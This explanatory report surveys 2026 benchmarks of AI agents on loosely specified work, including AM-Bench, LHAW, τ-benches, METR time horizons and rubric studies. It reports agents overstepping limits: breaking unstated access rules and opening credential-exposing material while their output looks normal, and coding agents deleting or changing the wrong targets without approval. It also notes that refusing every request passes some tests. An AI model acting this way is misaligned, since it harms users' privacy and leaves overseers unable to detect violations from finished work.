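Requests from real employees avoid the problem of planted clues. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects requests that staff at an AI startup with more than 100 employees made to an internal agent between March and May 2026. The employees uploaded files and expected documents, spreadsheets, web pages or code in return.

The best combination of model and agent program, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.663 out of 1 on 120 tasks that people had checked. On the full set of 852 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.766 in a different agent program. These are average quality scores, so 0.663 doesn't mean the agent completed 66% of the tasks. The tests date from June 2026 and didn't include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so current agents would probably do better.

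The scores depend heavily on the agent program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three programs but only 0.458 in a fourth, which often blocked the model's actions until someone approved them. An employer who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model didn't understand the company's work.

AI also graded the work. It ranked text much as people did, with a correlation of 0.79 across 24 examples. For work it judged by appearance, such as slides, the correlation was −0.26, so the visual scores don't reliably indicate what an employee would accept.

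Zhong and colleagues removed much of the unwritten context when they prepared the tasks. They started with 5,291 candidates and kept the 852 (16%) that passed their checks, one of which was that the request made sense by itself. They then rewrote each one as a single complete instruction. An employee's request for "the usual slides for Thursday", for example, would have had to be filled in or dropped. Many candidates failed for unrelated reasons, such as missing files, so the 84% they removed is not an estimate of how often employees leave out context.

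Some company knowledge probably still mattered. Marketing and finance tasks were harder than most, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that company-specific conventions are part of the reason. People outside the startup cannot check this because the tasks contain confidential material and remain private.

### Customer service tests with a complete policy

The best-known tests of customer service agents come from Sierra, a company that builds such agents for other businesses. In τ-bench (2024) and the later τ²-bench, an agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, then talks to a customer played by a language model. A program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state and told the customer any required facts.

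When Sierra launched τ-bench, the best agent succeeded on fewer than half of the airline and retail tasks. Scores are now much higher, partly because agents improved and partly because Sierra corrected many of the original tasks. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom*, which covers telephone and internet support, is 99.1%. For the airline tasks, the top score on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard was 80.0% on 20 November 2026.

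The airline score may understate how well agents follow the policy. The 39 highest entries on the leaderboard all fall between 75% and 80%, which suggests that the test causes some of the failures. OpenRouter reports that the simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too early. The checker also requires an exact text match, so an agent that gave a saving as "$23,552.50" would fail if the expected figure was 23553. Other tasks are too easy. If the policy forbids a cancellation, for example, an agent that refuses every request passes.

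These tests treat the written policy as complete, so they can't give an employee credit for knowing when to depart from it. In a version of the coffee grinder case, the checker would mark the representative wrong for making an exception and giving a refund.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) makes the policy harder to find by simulating a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. A typical task needs about 19 of them. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. Some of the agent's tools are also mentioned only in the documents.

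The best agent passed 25.5% of the banking tasks in March 2026. When the researchers gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best still passed only 39.7%. Agents misapplied rules they had been given, so unwritten knowledge and poor searching can't explain most of the failures. A company that saw its agent fail this often might wrongly conclude that its staff had knowledge nobody could write down.

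Agents have since improved on this test too. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page lists GPT-5.5 at 37.4%, in runs with a different set-up.

Sierra also found that GPT-5.5 passed 12 percentage points more tasks than GPT-5.2 while making about half as many searches per task. Making few searches is therefore not always careless, which weakens the Era study's evidence that agents stopped too soon. But the strongest agents in Sierra's test searched again whenever the customer mentioned something new, and the Era test had no customer to prompt them.

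Company rules can also be invisible to agents because they run inside software. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ServiceNow, a system for managing office work. When an agent assigns someone too many pieces of equipment, one automatic rule lowers that person's security clearance, and another then takes away equipment that requires a higher clearance. The agent sees only that its assignment succeeded. Letting agents see a log of every change to the database raised the share of tasks they completed by up to seven times. These rules are codified knowledge, so the company could solve much of the problem by giving the agent access to them.

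### Requirements that only the client knows

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), Sierra's newest test, comes closest to testing knowledge that exists only in people. An AI developer must build a customer service agent for a business using handbooks, transcripts, spreadsheets and recordings. On some tasks, 20 to 25 of the requirements appear in none of these materials, and the developer can learn them only by questioning a simulated client.

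The developers asked the client at most four questions. One developer searched three times for a memo that the records mentioned, decided that the gap was "inherent to the task", and delivered its agent without the rule. The client would have given the missing figure, $2,500, if asked. Another developer wrote a list of questions in a planning file and never sent them.

On the tasks with a client, agents averaged 0.16 if their developer asked no questions and 0.50 if it asked four or more. Asking probably helped, but developers that asked more may also have worked more carefully in other ways. Every question the researchers observed came after a developer noticed a contradiction in the records or a reference to something missing. As in the Era test, agents investigated when something looked wrong but not when the records looked complete.

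The overall scores are weaker evidence about unwritten requirements. Agents built by the best developer, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built by an expert who already knew all the requirements. Most of this gap comes from the banking tasks, where Opus 5's agents passed 5.9%. On the largest of these tasks, developers opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700 files, so they missed many of the business's written rules.

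Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench* announcement says that some of what a developer needs is in "the minds of your best frontline reps". The simulated client is a language model with a list of facts, and it can supply any of them when a developer asks the right question. It therefore represents only knowledge that people can state, while real clients may be unable to explain how they judge a good reply. Shi and colleagues leave changing requirements and disagreements between clients to future tests.

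## Experiments that remove information from agents' instructions

The Era study tested stated and hidden facts with different questions. Other researchers keep the task fixed and change only what the agent reads about it, so if the results get worse, the missing information is the likely cause.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes an early experiment of this kind. For the main test, professionals from 44 occupations turned their own work into tasks for AI models. The average task took an expert seven hours. Other professionals, who weren't told who had produced each result, rated 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as at least as good as the expert's. But the prompts supplied the full context, and the tasks excluded work that needs extensive tacit knowledge. Performance fell in a separate experiment with less context in the prompts. Those models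 are now well out of date, and later experiments distinguish between the kinds of information an agent might lack.

### Seven versions of each task

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 tasks from two existing tests. The tasks include scheduling meetings, filtering bank transactions and repairing broken software. The full version of each task states the goal (what to produce), the context (which files, people and tools to use) and the constraints (what the agent must not do or open). In each of six other versions, one of these three is either ambiguous or missing.

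In one task, the agent's full instructions are to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with no goal includes the file's name and some restrictions but no request.

The researchers ran five models in each of four agent programs, for 20 combinations. Each combination attempted every version three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A run counts as a success only if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if the agent obeyed the constraints in the full version, even if the version it read left them out.

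| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a clear goal, most agents broke no rules but didn't finish the task. The failure count makes them look worse than they were, because in about a third of the failures the agent had asked what to do and nobody replied. Asking is the right response when a manager's message only names a file.

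Ambiguous context made agents search more. They processed about 69% more text than with the full version, but succeeded much less often.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full information but ranked fourth and fifth out of five models on the average of the six reduced versions. A firm that chooses a model by its scores on carefully specified tasks may therefore choose badly if its managers write vague instructions.

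### Finished work that breaks an unstated rule

When the constraints were missing from their instructions, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks and broke at least one rule in every one of them. This is the most worrying result for a business because the work looks done. A customer who doesn't receive a refund will complain, and somebody will fix it. But if the agent issues the refund and also pastes the customer's card details into a note that the whole team can read, the case closes as usual and nobody looks at it again.

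Checking an agent's finished work may not reveal that the agent broke the rules. In one task, agents wrote a report from a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this task six times with the full instructions and six times with ambiguous constraints, using two agent programs. All twelve reports were identical, but in five of those runs the agent had broken the access rules. A manager could discover this only from the record of what the agent opened.

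An obvious objection is that the test grades agents on a rule they never saw, and the wording of some tasks strengthens this objection. One task, for example, asks the agent to find three possible times for a customer meeting. The full version forbids opening private profiles and "validation packets", and the tool that fetches the packet carries a warning that it exposes credentials. The missing-constraint version removes both the rule and the warning and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful", but an agent that follows this instruction fails.

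The 0% success rate is poor evidence that agents lack common sense, because an employee given the same tool would probably have used it too. A new assistant would be expected to know, without being told, not to read other people's passwords while arranging a meeting. But she can apply that rule only if she can tell what she is about to open, and here she would see a tool for getting the "complete validation packet for this task".

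The version with ambiguous constraints is somewhat fairer. In the meeting task, it still forbids fetching clearly secret material, but it describes the packet as necessary for the agent's submission. Across all 48 tasks, agents broke the rules in just over half of the runs of this version.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) offers better support for the reply. In each of its 205 scenarios, a simple request left out a requirement, such as protecting someone's privacy, that the agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed only 48.3% of the scenarios. The study dates from February 2026, so newer models may do better.

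The objection is about whether to blame the agent, but the firm suffers the same harm either way. Stating the rules is also an easy remedy, since agents obeyed them in 98.7% of runs when the instructions and tool descriptions stated them clearly.

### Estimating the gain from clarification

Because nobody answered the agents' questions, Huang and colleagues had to estimate how much answers would have helped. If an agent made a clarification request during a run, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and agent program on the full version of the task:

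J′ = (1 − C) × J + C × F

J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. F is the share of the three matching full-version runs that succeeded. The estimated gain is the average of J′ − J over all runs.

For the missing-goal version, the calculation is:

- Agents asked in 31.8% of runs.
- Of the runs in which they asked, 95.2% had failed. The matching full-version runs succeeded 80.3% of the time, so answers would have turned 0.952 × 0.803 = 76.4% of the runs with questions from failures into successes.
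- A few runs had succeeded despite the missing goal. Replacing their results with a full-version average below 100% takes off 0.9 percentage points.
- The gain is 0.318 × (76.4% − 0.9%), or about 24 percentage points.

This raises the estimated success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. The table gives the results for all six versions.

| Version | Runs in which the agent asked | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
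|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answering agents' questions would have helped little in the missing-constraint version because agents seldom asked any. An agent can easily tell when an instruction has no goal, but an instruction without its constraints looks complete, as some of the Era records did.

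The estimates are probably too high because they assume that a single request would recover all the missing information and that the agent would then work as well as if it had known from the start. They also don't count any rules the agent broke before asking.

### Agents that could ask a simulated user

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, tested what happens when agents get answers to their questions. The researchers took tasks from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which involves fixing faults in code. A language model deleted one or two pieces of information from each set of instructions, producing 285 shortened versions. In a payroll task, for example, it deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's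 total earnings but left a column heading from which an agent might infer it.

A second language model played the user. It had the original instructions and could supply the deleted details if the agent asked. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, averaged across the models tested.

| Source of tasks | Full instructions | Shortened, no user | Shortened, with a user to ask | Share of the loss recovered |
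|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

The size of the drop in performance depended partly on which shortened tasks the researchers included. For half of the MCP-Atlas tasks, agents had failed every trial without the missing information. On these, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 14%, then recovered to 70% when it could ask a user for the missing information. On tasks where agents in the trials had reliably inferred the missing detail, it scored 90% without a user to ask.

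Even when agents could ask someone for the missing information, they usually scored well below their original scores. Some never asked, and others asked about the wrong thing. This is another reason to treat the AM-Bench estimates as optimistic. LHAW also made asking easier than usual, because its instructions warned agents that information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

The two studies differ on whether vague wording is worse than no information. AM-Bench found lower success when information was missing than when it was vague. In one LHAW comparison, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of tasks after the researchers deleted details, but on 19.2% after they replaced them with vague phrases such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases encourage confident wrong guesses, whereas a gap may be easier to notice. The studies altered their instructions in different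 ways, so both results could be right.

Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive questions would seem, by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was. They ran it 300 times on MCP-Atlas tasks under each description. With no user to ask, it passed an average of 39.3% of the checks on each task.

| What the agent learned about the user | Questions asked | Gain in checks passed |
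|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Nothing extra | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked the very busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting user, but kept about two-thirds of the gain. Extra questions became less useful, as going from 124 to 186 added 6.6 points, while going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3. A manager can therefore adjust how often an agent interrupts her by telling it how busy she is, though with this model she would lose some useful questions along with the unnecessary ones.

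### Coding agents that guess

A wrong guess does more harm when an agent can delete things. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on maintaining software systems, with tasks such as deleting old files or reversing a faulty release. They wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 tasks, 2,208 prompts in all. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained area or a system other people relied on. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

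When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, depending on the combination of model and agent program. This is 27% to 46% of all runs, since agents often took no action.

The most important detail was the target. When the instruction named it exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were correct and stayed within bounds. That fell to 8.6% with the vaguest instructions, where a phrase such as "the old one" could refer to several things. Agents usually picked a plausible candidate instead of checking. Missing information doesn't explain every mistake, because agents given the exact target still did more than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

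The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread. They should have been much more cautious in the second case if they followed the rule of asking when the expected damage outweighs the burden of a question. Sonnet responded to the burden of asking in the LHAW test, but its instructions said when to interrupt, whereas the coding agents had to work out that higher stakes called for more care. Ji and colleagues tested older or smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger current models may be more careful.

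They recommend naming the exact target and requiring human approval for changes to shared systems. For a refund, a shop could give the agent an order number instead of asking it to sort out "the grinder customer", since several customers might fit that description.

### Training agents to ask

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't always work. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Several groups have therefore trained models to ask.

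Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question according to how much its answer helps a model predict what the user wants:

reward = [log P(goal after the answer) − log P(goal before the question)] / L

P is the probability the model assigns to the text of the user's true goal, and L is the length of that text. If the answer to a question raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the numerator is log 4, or about 1.39. A question whose answer leaves the probability unchanged earns zero, the same as not asking, and one whose answer lowers it earns a negative reward. During training, the simulated user gives details only in reply to specific questions, so the model can't earn rewards by asking for everything at once.

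The researchers used this method to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of an agent. They tested it with five agents on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. The small model asked about 1.2 questions per task and raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%.

The improvement is small partly because the agents were weak. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions and 17.8% with the trained model's help. When Deng and colleagues gave that agent the user's whole goal at the start, it succeeded on 18%. The questions provided nearly all the benefit of full information, but the agent failed most tasks for other reasons.

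An answer can also be informative without being useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline she prefers would reveal something about her but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when she has to arrive would help.

They therefore measure a question by its effect on the result. They run the agent several times from the same point in a task, both with and without the question, and subtract the average score without it from the average score with it. If the agent succeeds in three of four runs after asking and one of four without asking, the question's measured effect is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. They repeat the measurement during training because a question may become less useful as the agent gets better at managing without the answer. A small model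 trained this way had the highest average score in all ten of their comparisons, with its largest lead, 13.2 points, on travel planning.

Both methods need a simulated user with a definite goal. They could teach an agent to find out whether a manager wants a refund or store credit, but they help less when the manager hasn't yet decided what a fair refund policy would be.

### Agents that ask well, guess or ask too often

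The number of questions an agent asks does not reliably show how useful its questions are. On the MCP-Atlas tasks in LHAW, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from having a user to ask, although GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per attempt and Sonnet about 0.8. On the coding tasks, however, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and gained 22 points, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing.

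To ask good questions, an agent must notice that information is missing and judge whether the answer would change what it does next. Agents that guess either miss the gap or fill it with a plausible answer. Agents that ask too often notice gaps but don't judge which ones matter. Deng and colleagues found that raising the limit on questions improved success up to a point, after which more questions didn't help or made the results worse.

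How a question is worded and what it asks about also matter. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions. The most common fault was combining several questions in one, which makes it harder for the user to answer them all. Questions about the wrong information appeared in 41% of all attempts in which the agent asked questions, but in 58% of the failed ones.

The agent program a model runs in can affect how often it asks the user for clarification. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs with missing or ambiguous information when it ran in a program called NullClaw, but in only 3% in OpenClaw. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own program and 10.5% in another. They suspect that OpenAI's program makes asking easier by offering it as a tool. A firm whose agent guesses too much could therefore try a different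 program before paying for a different model.

An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, counts this separately from asking a question and from failing to notice the gap. In the grinder case, carrying on would be riskier than proposing a refund for the manager to correct, because the money could leave the account before she read the message.

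## Agents' results on work that is hard to specify and grade

Better instructions and better questions both help an agent with what it doesn't know, but newer models may need less help. If unwritten knowledge set a fixed limit on automation, scores on loosely specified work should level off even as models improved.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. There is no answer key, so evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

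In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, which would be about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

This is strong evidence against a fixed barrier, because the type of work and the standard stayed the same for thirteen months and people judged whole products. The agents of 2025 didn't fail on about ninety of these projects for lack of knowledge that only a person can have.

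Better judgement doesn't account for all of the rise. Evaluators found roughly 36% of the first agents' deliverables incomplete, and about 18% had damaged or unusable files. An agent that only learned to finish its work and save it properly would have improved a good deal. That would not have fixed poor quality, which was the most common complaint at about 46%. These figures don't show how much each kind of improvement contributed to the rise.

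The index is a much weaker test of knowledge that belongs to one firm, because clients write freelance briefs for outsiders. A client who wants a returns page redesigned has to attach the logo, name the colours and explain who the customers are. The freelancer doesn't know about the courier's early scans either, so the agent and the freelancer start from the same documents. The index also leaves out projects that need a team or a conversation with the client. Clients tend to send out work that is easy to separate from the rest of the business, and Garicano and colleagues' model implies that this is the work AI can most easily take over. A score of 41.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of an employee's job an agent could do.

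OpenAI's GDPval, which gave models the full context of each task, has the same limitation.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. It can be written as

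P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If k is 1 and h is 27 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

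METR relied on people's judgement to assess work without a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

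Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. The two results are compatible, because designs can improve for a long time before any is good enough to use. METR's staff were also judging what would be useful to METR, which depends on what the organisation has already tried and what it worries about. A clever outsider might fail because they lack that knowledge, so the result doesn't isolate poor judgement as the cause.

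Time horizons have the same limitation as the Remote Labor Index. METR (2026) noted in January that its tasks are self-contained and involve no continuing exchange with a person, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration. The people it timed were skilled but new to the task. Kwa and colleagues checked how much familiarity matters with a small set of jobs from METR's own code, on which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours, and an agent that completed it might save an experienced employee only that much time.

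### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Software is useful for comparing quality that a program can check with quality that it can't, because the same work can be graded on both. A program can test a proposed code change, and a maintainer, the person responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it.

In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from established open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the changes that METR reviewed by hand was fit to merge as it stood. Common faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy formatting. In March, METR (2026) reported a larger comparison using agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.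 METR did not treat this result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents could not revise their work after feedback as human developers would.

Those models are now old, and newer tests include the maintainer's standards in the score. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a test by the coding company Cognition that measures whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. In an intermediate version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works alone on one reported problem in a real project. Its solution is graded with hidden tests and a checklist that a maintainer wrote. The checklist covers whether the change works, breaks anything else, and follows the project's style and conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

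To do well, an agent has to infer conventions from existing code, as a new employee would. But the checklist records only the part of the maintainer's undocumented knowledge that she could put into words, so the test leaves out anything she would notice in a bad change but couldn't describe.

METR's 2025 trial tested how AI affected experienced developers' speed on projects they already knew well. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, yet afterwards still believed it had made them faster. METR proposed several possible reasons, including that the developers relied on unstated knowledge of the codebase that the AI lacked, that the AI's suggestions were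 often unreliable, and that the developers were already quick at this work.

The slowdown has probably disappeared. In February, METR (2026) reported that in a follow-up with newer tools, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although neither estimate rules out a small slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, so it probably missed some of the largest savings. The developers' unstated knowledge probably didn't become easier to find between the two trials, so better tools can evidently make up for lacking it, at least when the person who has it is still there to correct them.

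At Google, a person usually still guides or checks the AI's work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-written share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, and that developers review this code. But *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt, reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end.

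Of the two percentages, the second is closer to what a firm needs to know before it removes people. An engineer who spends ten minutes telling an agent which of two systems is about to be retired may write no code, but the change would have been wrong without her. The 88% doesn't show how many interventions supplied information the agent lacked. Engineers may also have stepped in because the agent made ordinary mistakes, or from habit.

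The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data of this sort discredits forecasts based on time horizons. He calculates that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. The difference between contractors' and insiders' working times could explain part of this gap. If the companies measured tasks by their own employees' time, adjusting for that difference by a factor of 5 to 18 would reduce OpenAI's ratio from 33 to between about 2 and 7.

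### Why checkable work improves faster

Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, needs a score for every attempt. In a common version, the model tries the same task several times, and training makes attempts that scored above the task's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. For example, suppose a model tries to fix a bug 16 times and four attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so training weights each success by +0.75 and each failure by −0.25. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task.

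Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the work. An illustrative training run with 1,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each produces 16,000 attempts to grade. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, a program would grade them all for $16. An expert paid $60 an hour who spent 15 minutes on each would cost $240,000. Some outcomes also arrive too late to be useful. A shop learns within seconds whether a refund went to the right card, but it needs months to learn whether the customer stayed.

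AI companies therefore often use a second model as the judge and give it a rubric, a written list of what to look for. This is much cheaper than using an expert, but the judge may miss what experts value. If it can't tell a tactful refusal from a merely polite one, it gives both the same score, and training doesn't favour tact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict on theoretical grounds that prolonged training on an incomplete objective will even worsen whatever the objective omits, wherever doing so raises the score.

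Recent progress fits this account. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

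Agents are also improving at work that is hard to grade, though more slowly than at tasks a program can check. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold, even though it includes projects such as animations and floor plans, which no program can grade for a client's approval. Some of what models learn from checkable tasks, such as planning and checking their own work, presumably carries over to these projects.

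### Preferences that a rubric leaves out

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much of what people value a rubric fails to capture. They gathered 317 million existing judgements of 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements included decisions to merge code or accept papers, editors' selections, prizes and readers' votes. From these they built 42 prediction tasks, such as guessing which research papers won awards.

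For each task they compared three predictors:

- The first used only programs, which can check whether code runs or count the words in a paragraph. Spangher and colleagues call what it captures verifiable.
- The second added written criteria, such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" for a proof, which a language model applied to each text. What the criteria add is articulable.
- The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements, with the other scores as extra information. What it predicts beyond the second is the articulability gap, the possibly tacit part.

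They scored each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that programs and written criteria capture together is

share = (AUC of programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories posted to Reddit, the AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, which gives 0.165/0.292, or about 57%.

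| What people judged | Share captured by programs and written criteria |
|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 72–92% |
| Mathematics tasks | 74–92% |
| Jokes, by readers' votes | about 85% |
| Research papers, by prizes | 64% |
| Research papers, by acceptance | 61% |
| Research papers, by citations | 58% |
| Stories, by readers' votes | 57% |
| Stories, by experts' best-of lists | 100% |

Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%, depending on the task. Even in mathematics, checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the questioner would accept on a question-and-answer site, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria reached about 0.65. Questioners were choosing largely on something other than correctness, such as how easily they could follow the argument.

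The gap was usually widest where many people contributed to the judgement and narrowest where a few experts picked winners. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds and keeps revising. Another possible explanation is that experts who pick winners work from published criteria, which would make their choices easier to describe.

The researchers tried to rule out poor rubrics as the cause of the gaps. They searched for criteria in repeated rounds, estimated from the rate of new discoveries how much the undiscovered ones could add, and improved the wording until it stopped helping. None of this closed the gaps. They also tried to remove clues unrelated to quality, such as a text's posting time. They claim to have ruled out several other explanations, but not to have measured tacit knowledge. When two people examined texts that the trained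 model rated highly and the criteria underrated, they could often name what was good about them, such as clear writing or a surprising ending, but struggled to describe it further.

The trained model, a small one with eight billion parameters, learned the supposedly tacit part from examples. The gaps therefore show what a written standard omits, not what AI cannot learn. Susskind drew this distinction between how a person explains a skill and how a machine acquires it. The method can't detect any shared preference that the trained model also missed.

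Omissions from the standard change decisions. When the two predictors disagreed about which paper was most likely to be cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the other predictor. For accepted mathematics answers, the ratio was only 1.4.

Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before deciding how to use AI. If it is small, instructions and rubrics will probably be enough, but if it is large, a developer should look for ways to learn from people's actual choices. They advise leaving a judgement with people when no learning method recovers what matters, though they call this advice speculative. A refund team could do the same. A program can check the deadline, and a model could learn tone from several thousand replies that senior staff had accepted or rewritten. The owner would still decide whether the shop should treat an eleven-year customer better than a new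 one, because there may be no settled preference for a model to learn.

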